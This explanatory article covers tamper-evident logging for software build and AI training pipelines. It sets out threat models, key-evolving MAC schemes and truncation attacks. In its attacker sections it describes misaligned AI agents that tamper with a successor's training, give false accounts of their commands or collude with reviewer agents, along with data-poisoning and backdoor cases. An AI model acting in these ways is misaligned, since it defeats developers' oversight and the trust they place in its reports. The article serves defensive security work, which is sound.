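# Tamper-Evident Remote Logging of Build and Training Pipelines

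## What a remote log protects and what it cannot

Tamper-evident remote logging copies a computer's records, as the computer makes them, to a second system under separate control, in a form that lets a later reader detect changes. These records, called logs, list who logged in, which programs ran, what failed and when. Administrators read them to find faults, and investigators read them to reconstruct break-ins. Both assume that nobody has edited the logs. That assumption is unreliable after a break-in, because the log usually sits on a disk that the intruder may have controlled for weeks.

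The *logged machine* is the computer whose activity is recorded, and the *log store* is the separate system that receives and keeps the records. Taking over the logged machine on a Tuesday does not give an intruder control of the records that reached the log store on Monday.

This matters most for products that reveal little about how they were made, because anyone who wants to know has to rely on the records. A user cannot tell from an installed program which source code went into it, and it is even harder to trace the billions of numbers in a trained AI model back to the data and code that produced them.

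### The two pipelines and their records

A build pipeline turns source code into a program that users can install. Programmers commit their changes to a repository, which keeps every version of the source. A build server fetches one of those versions and its dependencies, which are libraries the program needs that other people wrote. A compiler translates all of it into machine code, and the publisher signs and releases the result. Each step leaves a record. The repository keeps the author and date of every commit, the package manager lists the exact version of each dependency, the compiler and the tests print their output, and the signing service records which file it signed and when.

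Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is an industry specification for securing this chain. Its format for build records is a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which inputs and steps produced an artifact. It has fields for the build parameters, the digests (short fingerprints) of the dependencies, the build platform's identity, the start and end times, and the resulting files. Some fields deserve more confidence than others. Recipients must check the parameters that came from outside the platform, but they take the platform's own parameters on trust. The dependency list is only a best effort, even at level 3, the highest current level for builds. The platform's identity stands for everything that must work faithfully for the record to be true, including the hardware and the staff.

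Two of the real attacks that SLSA lists show why that last point matters. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location from which users downloaded the product. A provenance record would have exposed this, because the file had not come from the expected build. At SolarWinds, the attackers compromised the build platform, which is the machine that would have written the record, and planted an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build.

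A training pipeline produces an AI model. *Sentry* (2025) describes it as running from dataset collection and preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. Engineers gather and clean the data, write the training code and set a configuration that includes the learning rate, batch size and random seed. The program then runs many thousands of optimiser steps. In each step it takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, so that a crash loses hours of work rather than weeks. At the end the developers evaluate a checkpoint and release it. The pipeline's records include dataset versions, code commits, the configuration file, a line of figures for each step or every few steps, the checkpoints, the evaluation scores and the machines' login history.

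The position paper *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes which of these a developer should bind to the finished model by signature. For training, it lists the dataset versions and sampling policy, the code commits, a snapshot of the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the type of accelerator chip, the start and end times, a checksum of the training log and digests of the output. For the release, it adds, among other things, scan results, a summary of evaluations and a statement of whether custom code comes with the weights. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype of a similar idea, a platform that runs the training job and then issues a signed bill of materials so that a verifier can match the dataset, the model and the metrics against hashes from the run.

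Both designs record more about the start and end of a training run than about the middle. A checksum taken when the run finishes fixes the training log at that moment, so if an intruder rewrote the log a week earlier, the checksum will match the rewritten version. According to *SciCheck* (2026), most integrity tools for machine learning validate the data and not the training process, and none produce a record that an outsider can audit independently. This gap is a bigger problem for training than for builds. SLSA build records are meant partly to let others rebuild the program, which is often affordable, but few organisations will repeat a month of training on a large cluster to settle a doubt.

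### Hashes, MACs, signatures and root access

A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-length digest, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same digest. The digest is meant to show whether a message has changed since the digest was computed, according to Dang in *Secure Hash Standard*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A digest stored next to the file gives no protection against an intruder, who can alter the file and replace the digest with a new one.

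A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key to the computation, so only someone with the key can produce a valid code. NIST's glossary entry *message authentication code (MAC)* describes it as a checksum that detects both intentional and accidental changes. Checking the code takes the same secret key as making it, as LibreTexts' *Definition* explains, so anyone who can verify a record can also forge one.

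A digital signature avoids this by using two keys, a private key for signing and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. The recipient can then show the signature to a third party as evidence that the claimed signer made it, a property that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls non-repudiation. This evidence is reliable only if the signer has kept the private key secret.

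Root access is administrator-level control of a Unix-like system such as Linux. Programs running as root bypass all permission checks by the kernel, the core of the operating system, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)*. An intruder with root access can generally edit the log, copy a key held in the machine's files or memory, and replace the logging program.

A logged machine cannot make its log tamper-evident just by signing the log and storing it locally. An intruder who gets the log also gets the signing key, and can write a new history with valid signatures throughout, unless the machine has been replacing its key after each record and destroying the old one.

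### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A record is *tamper-evident* if a later reader can detect that someone altered or removed it. It is *tamper-proof* if the attacker in question cannot alter or remove it. People often confuse the two. SLSA's explanation for lay readers compares its measures to the "tamper-proof seals" on food jars, then a few lines later refers to a tamper-evident seal on code. The jar's seal is also tamper-evident, because anyone can break it but the next customer will see that it was broken. A weaker term, tamper resistant, means that alteration is only difficult or costly, according to NIST's *Tamper resistant*.

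If an intruder deletes a tamper-evident log, investigators learn that records are missing and may learn how many, but they do not get the contents back.

"Tamper-proof" is also meaningful only with respect to a specified attacker. A paper printout in a locked room is tamper-proof against a network intruder with no accomplice in the building, but not against the caretaker. Similarly, a record that has reached a log store is tamper-proof against an intruder who controls only the logged machine, but at best tamper-evident against the people who run the store.

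### An example: thirty days of training

In a hypothetical example, a training run takes 100,000 optimiser steps over 30 days and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. At a steady pace, each step takes about 26 seconds and checkpoints are 7.2 hours apart. At the end of day 18, an intruder gains root access to the machines that run the training. The run finishes on schedule, and the operators don't discover the intrusion until day 41.

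| Time | Event | Steps completed | Checkpoints saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of day 1 | Training begins | 0 | 0 |
| End of day 18 | Intruder gains control | 60,000 | 60 |
| End of day 30 | Training ends | 100,000 | 100 |
| Day 41 | Operators discover the intrusion | 100,000 | 100 |

The end of day 18 is the *moment of compromise*, when the attacker gains enough control of the logged machine to change its records or its logging. The machines recorded the first 60,000 steps of the run before then and the remaining 40,000 under the attacker's control. The sixtieth checkpoint falls on the boundary between the two.

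The compromise is discovered about 23 days after it happens, and the intruder can use all of that time to tamper with old records as well as new ones. If the machines kept their logs only on their own disks, the operators on day 41 have no more reason to believe the entry for day 3 than the entry for day 25, since the intruder could have rewritten both. If the machines had been sending their records to a log store that the intruder never entered, the entries for the first 18 days were out of reach before the intruder arrived, except any that had not yet left the machines. The delay that creates this exception is the *tamper window*, the time between an event and the moment its record is beyond the attacker's reach.

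### The three limits of 1998

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method, requiring little computation, that stops an attacker from reading the entries a machine made before its compromise, or from changing them undetected. The method is designed for a machine that an attacker might gain control of and that only occasionally contacts a trusted one, such as an electronic wallet that connects to a bank's computer. Before describing the method, Schneier and Kelsey state three limits on any solution.

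No security measure can protect the entries written after the attacker has taken control, because from then on the machine writes whatever the attacker wants. The intruder may have made up a smooth, plausible series of error figures for the last 40,000 steps of the training run. Sending them to a log store does not help, because the store preserves whatever it receives, true or false. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey repeated the warning years later, saying that such logs work only if the machine has not yet been compromised when it writes them.

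Cryptography can reveal that log entries were deleted, but it cannot prevent the deletion. Schneier and Kelsey point out that prevention requires hardware that accepts new data but cannot erase existing data, such as a writable CD-ROM, a write-once disk, or a paper printout. Even detection requires the logging machine to eventually reconnect to the trusted one. A gap in the log could mean either that the machine did something illegitimate that was never recorded or that the attacker destroyed the record of something legitimate.

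The last limit is the most encouraging for data centre operators, because if a reliable, fast connection to the trusted machine is always available, the logged machine can send each entry as soon as it exists, and the problem that the 1998 method was designed to solve does not arise. Schneier and Kelsey treat how often to send entries as a trade-off. Someone who expects a compromise once a minute should send entries at least once or twice a minute, and someone who expects one rarely can send them rarely. Their method was for machines with poor connections, and the paper includes a variant in which a person starts a log by reading about 22 digits over the telephone.

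Build servers and training clusters normally have a permanent network connection, so they can rely mainly on remote storage, using cryptography to cover periods when the link is down and to check the log store. But a permanent link does not ensure that entries written under an intruder's control are true. Relying on remote storage also means trusting the log store. Schneier and Kelsey assume that no attacker can change what the trusted machine has stored, but in practice someone has to secure the log store against such changes.

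### Stoll's printers

An early version of the arrangement used paper. In August 1986 an intruder got into the computers of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, and the staff decided to watch him instead of shutting him out. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) recounts how they attached printers and recorders to the incoming lines and captured his every keystroke. Over ten months they saw him attack about 450 computers and enter more than 30. He held system-manager privileges, the equivalent of root, and switched off accounting and audit trails wherever he could, but he could not reach the printers or detect them. Schneier and Kelsey mention this use of printers in a footnote as a forerunner of what they wanted to achieve.

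The printers recorded traffic directly from the wire, without relying on the computer's own record of its activity, so they kept producing trustworthy records long after the compromise. A log sent out by the logged machine cannot do this. But the printers captured only traffic on the lines they monitored. Stoll had to infer some of the intruder's other break-ins because the man reached those sites by routes the laboratory did not monitor.

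The invented training run gives the date of the compromise, but real investigators have to work it out, and the logged machine's own entries are poor evidence for it. Schneier and Kelsey concede that an attack may succeed without leaving any entry, in which case nobody can be certain that the machine was sound before a given time. They add that a careful attacker could even write entries for a fake attack hours after the real one. At Berkeley, better evidence came from a defence contractor in Virginia, whose modems the intruder had been using to dial out. The contractor's long-distance telephone records showed that his attacks had begun many months before the laboratory noticed him.

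## Who the attacker is and what they already control

When evidence shows that a break-in happened earlier than investigators thought, as telephone records did at Berkeley, it changes which log entries they can rely on, even though the log is the same.

A threat model defines what an attacker can and cannot do. For a log, it has to specify what the attacker controls, when they gained that control, and who they are colluding with. Collusion matters because an intruder who cannot reach the log store alone might be able to delete records from it with its administrator's help.

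### Who might attack a training pipeline

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists four types of actor who might secretly modify an AI system. It considers nation-states the most likely, because they have strong motives, large budgets and a record of similar operations against industrial control systems. Insiders are employees with legitimate access who may be working for a foreign intelligence service or acting on ideology or a grievance. Terrorist organisations have less money and skill, so they tend towards crude methods such as planting bad text in public datasets. The fourth type is a misaligned AI agent, which developed goals in training that its developers did not intend. The paper leaves out criminals who want money, since ransomware and theft pay better for less effort.

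These rankings are Banerjee and Aarne's judgements, and some of the scenarios are forecasts. Data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data, has already happened. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. The scenario in which a misaligned model tampers with its successor's training to pass on its own goals is a prediction. Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to do this, but may gain them in the near future. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests are some reason to doubt that current models lack the agency, although breaking into a computer is a different task from shaping another model's goals.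 It is less speculative that models will have the opportunity, because AI companies already use them to write code and many of these companies want to automate AI research.

Banerjee and Aarne worry that after a sudden jump in capability, the head of an AI company might be tempted to give a model a secret loyalty, so that it covertly works for that person. Senior leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

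The formal models define attackers by what they control, without including their motives, because a log's designers can't determine what to defend against from the type of actor. A nation-state, for example, can break in over the network, recruit an employee or compromise a supplier, and each route gives it control of different machines.

### Which machine the designers distrust

Schneier and Kelsey's model has three parties. An untrusted machine keeps the log, a trusted machine checks it, and a verifier, which can be a person or a machine, may read certain kinds of entry but must not be able to change any. "Untrusted" means that the guarantees about the machine's earlier entries must hold if it is compromised, not that they expect it to be. The attacker takes over the untrusted machine at some point and has no help from the trusted one. An attacker who also takes over the verifier may be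 able to read entries, but still cannot alter them undetected.

Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, describe WinSeal, a newer system that records the requests programs make to the Linux kernel and sends the records to a remote server. They consider a remote attacker with no privileges, a local user without administrator rights, and an attacker who has gained root access. Against root, they aim only to stop the attacker from deleting, inserting or modifying records among those the machine had already logged. They assume that the server is out of the attacker's reach and that machines can add records to it but never change or remove them.

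Mishra and Sekar's threat model has two versions, which differ in the network connection. Model A assumes a fast connection that is always on. Records reach the server after a very short tamper window, and Mishra and Sekar think that sending them off the machine is enough by itself in most settings. Model B assumes an intermittent connection, so records may sit on the logged machine for long periods. WinSeal then needs to attach a MAC to each record to make tampering detectable, but an intruder can still delete unsent records.

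A laptop fits model B and a build server usually fits model A. But a server can shift to model B, because even a network interruption of less than a second causes records to pile up on the machine. An intruder who can disrupt the network may be able to cause this shift at a convenient moment, so an operator who relies on model A should also plan for outages.

Both of these designs trust the log store, but Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* does not. In its model, many clients send events to a completely untrusted central log store, and auditors regularly demand proof that it still holds the same events. At least one auditor must be honest, and clients are trusted to follow the protocol only while they insert an event.

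Older work relies on forward integrity, the property that stealing today's keys does not allow undetected changes to earlier records. It assumes that the log keeper is honest until some moment of failure, and it protects only events from before that moment. In the slides for a talk, Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody knows when the log keeper turned malicious. Auditors who never trusted the log keeper don't need to know when this happened.

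### The clean start

A system that protects the records made before a compromise works only if logging began before the compromise. Mishra and Sekar explicitly assume that no attacker has root access when logging begins, or for a few seconds afterwards while the logging system sets itself up. They say that, since logging usually begins just after the machine boots, this amounts to assuming that the attacker did not have root before the machine started.

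It is reasonable to assume that a new machine with a sound operating system is clean when logging starts. This is less reasonable for a machine that restarts in the middle of a long training run, because an intruder who broke in earlier may have left a program that starts with the machine. Restarting the logging system does not clean the machine, so the operators would need to reinstall it from a source that the intruder could not have altered.

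Schneier and Kelsey similarly assume that the untrusted machine is uncompromised when logging begins. It shares a secret with a trusted machine before the first entry, and the protection of all later entries derives from that secret. An attacker who is present at that moment can copy the secret and later rewrite the log from the beginning with valid codes. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that their telephone variant resists practical attacks only if nobody compromised the machine before the log existed.

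If an intruder already controlled the machine when logging began, remote storage still preserves the intruder's first version of events, which the intruder cannot revise after learning what the investigators know. But an entry from that machine cannot be trusted just because it is early.

### From one worker to the whole company

Large training runs spread their work across many machines, called workers. An **intruder with root on one worker** can change the records on its disk, the records it has not yet sent and everything it reports from then on. The worker's earlier records in the log store survive if its credentials only allow it to add records. The other workers' records also survive if each worker has its own signing key. *Secure Network Provenance* (Zhou, Fei and colleagues, 2011) analyses networks in which an attacker controls an unknown subset of the machines. It finds that a compromised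 machine can lie about its own inputs but cannot forge messages from other machines. For example, if worker 7 falsely claims to have received a result from worker 8, it cannot produce worker 8's signature on that result.

An **intruder with credentials for the scheduler**, the program that assigns jobs to machines, may be able to alter a training run without root on any machine. Suppose that in the thirty-day example the intruder stops the job at step 60,000 and restarts it from the sixtieth checkpoint with a different dataset. Every worker runs the restarted job and accurately records the new dataset's hash, but the log attributes the change to the engineer whose credentials were stolen. Investigators can trust the rest of the log's record of the job only if the scheduler has no control over logging. Many schedulers can start jobs with administrator rights, and an intruder who can do that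 has root on every worker.

An **insider with legitimate access** can do harm without touching the log. An engineer who is allowed to edit the training data can add poisoned examples, and the pipeline will record an authorised edit. The log entry is still evidence that this account made this change at this time. That evidence is useful if the engineer cannot administer the log store and does not share the account with colleagues. Someone also has to read the log, and Banerjee and Aarne note that insiders know where the monitoring gaps are.

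An **AI agent working inside the pipeline** may edit code, start jobs and summarise the results. From its first task, it controls whatever its permissions cover. If it runs under an engineer's account, it can do roughly what the engineer can, but much faster. Records of its commands survive if a system outside its control makes them, but its own explanation of why it ran a command may be false. Collusion is also harder to rule out than with people, because a second agent reviewing the first may be built on the same model and share its faults. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and have them check each other's work, which would reduce this risk.

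When the suspect is the **developer company itself**, the attacker controls nearly everything described so far, including the clean start. The company can train a model one way and log a different run, but it cannot replace records it has already sent to an outsider. Schneier and Kelsey mention using their method on a computer whose owner is only marginally trusted and might want to alter past records. The log can show only what the company said and when it said it, and only if the recipient is independent of the company.

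The **operator of the log store** did not make the records but can delete them, alter them, or show different versions to different readers (a split view). Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop whoever holds the records from destroying them, so they aim to detect it. The store must regularly publish signed commitments, short values that fix the entire log up to that point. Changing an old entry then contradicts a commitment that someone else already holds. An auditor or independent witness must keep and compare these commitments, because tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

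Two of these attackers working together can do things that neither can do alone. An intruder who controls a worker and an ally who runs the log store can replace the worker's entire history, and the worker will confirm the new version. Crosby and Wallach defend against this by having each client pass the store's commitment to auditors immediately after inserting an event, so a client that later joins the conspiracy cannot take back what it has already passed on. Zhou and colleagues point out that two compromised workers can also exchange messages secretly while otherwise behaving normally, and the honest machines may have no evidence of the exchange.

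Some designs make collusion easier by removing the trusted machine. Schneier and Kelsey describe a variant in which one ordinary machine keeps the starting secret for another's log. An attacker who compromises both can alter the entire log. Schneier and Kelsey suggest keeping the same log in parallel with several such partners, so that the attacker would have to compromise all of them, but they call this imperfect.

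| Attacker | What they can alter | What survives | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root on one worker | That worker's unsent and future records | Its earlier stored records, and other workers' records | Clean start, a store that only accepts additions, a separate key for each worker |
| Scheduler credentials | The code, data and settings of future jobs | Earlier stored records, and accurate records of the altered jobs | The scheduler cannot change the logging or get root on workers |
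| Insider | Anything their permissions cover | What changed, when, and under which account | The insider does not administer the store, and accounts are not shared |
| AI agent in the pipeline | Anything its permissions cover, and its own explanations | Records of its commands made by other systems | The logging runs outside the agent's control |
| Developer company | Every record before it leaves the company | What the company reported, and when | An independent recipient outside the company |
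| Log store operator | Stored records, and which version each reader sees | The ability to detect changes, but not necessarily the contents | At least one honest auditor keeps and compares commitments |
| Worker and store operator together | The worker's whole history | The ability to detect changes to entries already covered by an auditor's commitment | Commitments reached the auditor before the collusion began |

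### A correct log of false input

None of the protections in the table ensures that a record's content is true, and Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client can insert garbage into their log.

Sometimes the attacker controls only the data that the logged machine takes in. In the DeepSeek case, a perfect training log would have recorded which repositories the developers downloaded, with correct hashes of files that contained the planted text. The attacker needed no access to DeepSeek's computers, so there was no break-in for investigators to find. Such an attack also needs little text. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents averaged 1,150 tokens (word fragments) each, or about 287,000 in total.

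An accurate record is still useful here, because once someone identifies a poisoned source, the developers can look up which training runs used it. But they may not be able to identify the source by reading the data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

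In other cases the machine sends false reports about its own condition. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, a paper on detecting machines that misbehave in arbitrary ways, gives the example of a storage server that falsely reports that its disk is full. The paper classes this as undetectable because an honest server with a full disk would send the same message, and nobody can verify the report without knowing the actual state of the disk. A training worker could exploit the same ambiguity by reporting a hardware fault to explain a missing hour of records.

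*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) eventually detects any fault whose effects reach a correct machine, and links it to the machine responsible. But Zhou and colleagues point out that it cannot handle machines that lie about their local inputs. Their own system cannot detect such lies automatically either, but it keeps the machines' claims about their inputs visible because a human investigator may recognise one as false.

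### The patient attacker

A sceptic could object that tamper-evident logging helps only against clumsy intruders. A patient one can leave the old records alone and send ordinary-looking new ones for months while carrying out the attack. Schneier and Kelsey call this the primary limitation of their work. The log might even do harm, since a compromised machine can supply reassuring answers. *Secure network provenance*, the web page of the University of Pennsylvania project that Zhou and colleagues belong to, warns that such a system can become a liability if operators stop investigating an attack because everything looks fine.

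Waiting does not remove the traces of an intruder's break-in. The machine was still uncompromised when it recorded the steps the intruder took to get root, so those records are in the log store unless the intruder altered or deleted them within the tamper window. Mishra and Sekar suggest that attackers may prefer to leave such traces alone, because an analyst might overlook them, whereas tampering with a protected log is certain to be detected when someone checks it.

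False records also have to agree with evidence the intruder does not control. Suppose the intruder in the thirty-day example switches the dataset on day 19 but has the workers report the old one. The storage server's log may show that the workers read different files. Investigators can also load the seventieth checkpoint, measure its error on a fixed set of examples and compare the result with the figure the workers reported at the time. The intruder had to commit to that figure weeks earlier, without knowing which other records investigators would find.

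How well this comparison works depends on what the intruder did. Banerjee and Aarne expect that adding random noise to a model's weights would be easy to spot, because the error would jump above the logged curve. A well-made backdoor might leave the error almost unchanged, and the comparison would then miss it. Zhou and colleagues similarly limit their guarantee to behaviour that directly or indirectly affected at least one correct machine.

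The objection is right that a log showing nothing bad after a certain date is weak evidence that nothing bad happened. But the log is still useful, because the earlier records keep their value and the later ones give investigators specific claims to test. Testing them is hardest when the suspect is the developer company, which may own the storage servers and network equipment as well as the worker machines. An outsider would then need records from someone else, such as the data centre's landlord or electricity supplier.

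## Keys that change so that old records cannot be forged

Until a record leaves the logged machine, an intruder who gets root can edit it, and no outsider has a copy to compare it with. Cryptography can make the edit detectable if the machine keeps replacing its keys and destroying the old ones.

### Why a hash chain or a fixed key is not enough

In a hash chain, the machine stores each record with a hash computed from that record and the previous hash. Changing a record therefore changes its hash and every later one. But computing the hashes requires no secret, so an intruder can edit record 500, recompute the hashes from there to the end, and leave no visible break. The edit can be detected only if someone else already holds one of the original hashes from record 500 onward.

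A fixed signing key or MAC key does not help either, because an intruder with root can copy it.

Neither method provides forward integrity, the protection of earlier records against someone who steals the current keys. This protection must cover attempts to insert, alter, delete or reorder old entries. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining forward integrity in a 1997 technical report.

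Bellare and Yee divided time into periods and changed the MAC key at the end of each one. The machine numbered the entries within a period and added a final entry with their total. But an intruder who breaks in halfway through a period finds the key for the whole period, including the entries that recorded the break-in. *Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, therefore uses each key for only one entry, as Schneier and Kelsey did in 1998.

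### A new key for every entry

In Schneier and Kelsey's method, the logged machine and a trusted machine share a random secret, A(1), before logging starts. The logged machine holds the key A(j) when it is about to write entry j. In the steps below, H is a hash function, D(j) is the entry's data and W(j) is its type, such as "login" or "job start".

1. The machine derives an encryption key: K(j) = H("Encryption Key", W(j), A(j)).
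2. It encrypts D(j) with K(j).
3. It extends the hash chain: Y(j) = H(Y(j−1), encrypted D(j), W(j)). For the first entry, the previous value is a block of zeros.
4. It computes a tag, Z(j), which is the MAC of Y(j) under the key A(j).
5. It writes the type, the encrypted data, Y(j) and Z(j) to the log.
6. It computes the next key, A(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A(j)), and destroys A(j) and K(j).

Anyone who has A(j) can compute A(j+1), but recovering A(j) from A(j+1) is infeasible. The trusted machine kept A(1), so it can recompute every key in the sequence. An intruder on the logged machine finds only the current key, and can compute later keys from it but not earlier ones.

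The encryption lets the trusted machine control who can read each entry. To read entry 7, an auditor asks the trusted machine for the key and states the entry's type. The trusted machine can refuse if the auditor has no right to entries of that type. If the auditor lies about the type, the trusted machine computes a key that does not decrypt the entry. An auditor who receives the right K(7) still cannot forge the entry's tag, because K(7) does not reveal A(7). The chain covers the encrypted data, so people can check it without being able to read the entries.

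The method depends on the last step, erasing the old key. An intruder who takes over after the machine has written entry j, but before it has replaced the key, gets A(j) and can rewrite that entry. Erasure can also fail. KennyLoggings, a 2020 system that signs records inside the Linux kernel, prepares 200,000 keys in advance and has to overwrite each one after use, for example with zeros. Hoang and colleagues warn that a compiler may remove these writes because they look useless. Their system, QuickLog, avoids this problem by writing each new key over the old one.

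The stock of prepared keys, about 3.2 megabytes, creates another risk. In a side-channel attack, an intruder without root infers the contents of protected memory from indirect signs such as timing. An intruder who obtained the prepared keys this way would have the keys for entries the machine had not yet written, including those that would record the intruder getting root.

### Four entries and an intruder

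Suppose one worker in the thirty-day example loses its network connection near the end of day 18 and writes its entries to its own disk. The intruder gains control just after entry 3.

| Entry | Content | Key for the tag | Key left on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The training job saves checkpoint 60 | A(1) | A(2) |
| 2 | An engineer's account logs in from an unknown address | A(2) | A(3) |
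| 3 | The same account gets root | A(3) | A(4) |
| 4 | "Routine disk check", written by the intruder | A(4) | A(5) |

The intruder wants to hide the login, so they replace entry 2 and recompute Y(2) and Y(3), which requires no key. They cannot compute the matching tags because the machine has destroyed A(2) and A(3). They then add entry 4 to the altered chain, with a correct tag under A(4).

When the trusted machine receives the log, it recomputes the keys from A(1) and checks each tag. Z(1) matches, so entry 1 is intact. Z(2) fails, which shows that someone changed the log. Z(3) also fails because Y(3) depends on Y(2), so the trusted machine cannot verify entry 3 even if the intruder did not change its content.

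Z(4) matches, so a verifier that checks only the last tag misses the alteration. Schneier and Kelsey recommend checking only that tag, reasoning that a correct MAC on one chain value authenticates every entry before it. Ma and Tsudik show that this fails when the intruder holds the last key, because the altered chain is consistent and its final tag is valid. They call this a delayed detection attack because the trusted machine can still discover the change later if it gets the whole log and checks every tag.

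The encryption may reveal the change sooner. The intruder no longer has K(2), so the replacement entry will probably decrypt to gibberish. Schneier and Kelsey therefore ask for a data format that readers can distinguish from gibberish. But encryption alone does not reliably detect changes, and a reader not allowed to see that type of entry would not notice anything wrong.

If the intruder deletes only entry 2, entry 3 moves into second place. The trusted machine then checks entry 3's tag with A(2), and the check fails. The trusted machine can also detect deletion of the whole file, because it has a record that the log exists. When logging starts, the logged machine sends the trusted machine the starting secret, encrypted and signed, and waits for a signed receipt. If no receipt arrives by a deadline, the logged machine writes an entry giving the reason and closes the log. Without this rule,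 an intruder could delete everything and claim that the receipt never came.

Entry 4 is false but passes every check. Schneier and Kelsey write in one sentence that the intruder cannot create future entries. This contradicts the limit they state at the start of their paper, and A(4) is the only secret needed to write entry 4.

### Truncation

Deleting entries 2 and 3 without replacing them works better for the intruder than editing them. Entry 1 remains, with a correct chain value and tag, as if the machine had stopped there. This attack, called truncation, suits an intruder well because the most recent entries recorded the break-in.

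Schneier and Kelsey address this with a closing record, a special final entry that the machine writes when it finishes a log. The machine then destroys the last key. The intruder cannot write a valid closing record right after entry 1, because that requires A(2). A log that never receives a closing record is therefore suspicious.

Ma and Tsudik object that a closing record does not help while the log is open. The trusted machine has no expected number of entries to check against, so it cannot distinguish a truncated log from one with few entries. They consider writing entries at a fixed rate, as heartbeats do, but think this would waste the logging machine's resources. This matters for a training worker, which may keep one log open for thirty days. Operators can reduce the problem by closing the log every hour and starting another, so that only the current hour lacks a closing record. Hoang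 and colleagues mention another method, proposed for KennyLoggings, in which an administrator has the logging machine sign a known message just before an audit. If the intruder has cut the log back to entry 1, the known message needs a tag under A(2), which the intruder cannot produce.

#### One tag for the whole log

Ma and Tsudik's own remedy is an aggregate tag, a single value that covers every entry so far. The machine computes an ordinary MAC for the new entry, hashes it together with the previous aggregate tag, and keeps only the resulting tag. After entry 3, it holds the tag for entries 1 to 3 and has destroyed the earlier tags. To pass off entry 1 as the complete log, the intruder would need the tag for entry 1 alone. They cannot extract that tag from the later one, and they cannot recompute it without A(1).

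QuickLog2, by Hoang and colleagues, combines the tags with less computation by using exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The intruder finds the XOR of the tags for entries 1, 2 and 3 and needs the tag for entry 1. The unknown tags for entries 2 and 3 hide it completely, as long as tags look like random numbers to anyone without the keys. XOR gives the same result in any order, so if several entries shared a key, the intruder could reorder them without changing the aggregate. QuickLog2 prevents this by giving every entry its own key.

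A single tag can show only whether the log as a whole is intact. If an intruder changes one character in an unimportant entry, the tag fails for the entire log, and investigators cannot tell which entries are still sound.

Keeping the intermediate tags would solve this, but if the machine stores them in readable form, an intruder can again truncate the log at any stored tag and present that tag as the current one. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a fix in Nitro, a system that records the requests programs make to the Linux kernel. Nitro keeps an XOR aggregate in memory and occasionally writes an encrypted copy of it to the log.

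To do this, Nitro keeps a secret state separate from the signing key. After each entry, it derives a new state and a new key from the old state. When it stores a tag, it also derives a random-looking mask from the old state, XORs the tag with the mask, and writes the result to the log. The new state then overwrites the old one, so nobody on the machine can compute the mask again. If Nitro had stored an encrypted tag after entry 2 in the example, the intruder could cut the log back to two entries but could not recover the tag that has to go with them.

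The auditor knows the starting state and can recompute every mask. To find the intact part of the log, they look for the last stored tag that matches the entries before it. If the intruder changed only entry 3, the tag stored after entry 2 still matches, so the auditor can rely on entries 1 and 2.

An intruder with root can destroy the stored tags along with the entries. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that recovering the intact part makes sense mainly when the machine soon copies its records to storage that nobody can rewrite. An append-only log store would serve the same purpose. The stored tags would then show which of the last few entries were in the log before the intruder began altering it.

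### What Nitro's security proof covers

Zhao and colleagues define *forward authenticity*, their version of forward integrity, as a game between an adversary and an honest logging system. The adversary first chooses the messages in the log. The system picks a random starting state and key, then tags the messages in order, replacing the state and key after each one. It gives the adversary the current state and key, the aggregate tag, and an encrypted copy of the tag after every message. The adversary then produces a list of messages and a tag of its own.

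The adversary wins if the auditor accepts the tag even though the list does not begin with all the original messages, unchanged and in order. The adversary can therefore win by altering a message or cutting off the end, but not by only adding messages after the originals, because nobody can stop an intruder from doing that. A scheme is secure if every practical adversary has only a negligible chance of winning. This adversary is stronger than most real intruders, who do not choose what the machine logs and would find only the few encrypted tags that Nitro stored.

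An attacker always wins this game against KennyLoggings, because it stores its tags unencrypted. For Nitro, Zhao and colleagues prove that the attacker's chance of winning is at most the chance of breaking one of the underlying functions plus the chance of guessing a tag. Nitro's tags are 64 bits long, so a guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Each processor core signs its own entries with separate keys, which multiplies the bound by 36 on their 36-core test machine, but the bound is still tiny. Because the keys are separate, the tags fix the order of entries within a core but not between cores, so investigators would have to rely on timestamps to order entries from different cores.

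The proof assumes that the functions deriving the keys and tags give results that nobody can tell from random without knowing the secret. Nitro uses a lightweight standard function called Chaskey for this. The other assumptions concern the machine:

- The auditor and the machine share the starting secret before any intruder arrives.
- Nobody can recover a value that the machine has overwritten.
- The intruder cannot read secrets from the kernel's memory before getting root.
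- The machine has time to sign the records of the break-in before the intruder gets root.

The last of these is the most questionable in practice because it depends on how quickly the machine signs a record. The game also leaves out records that an overloaded machine drops before signing.

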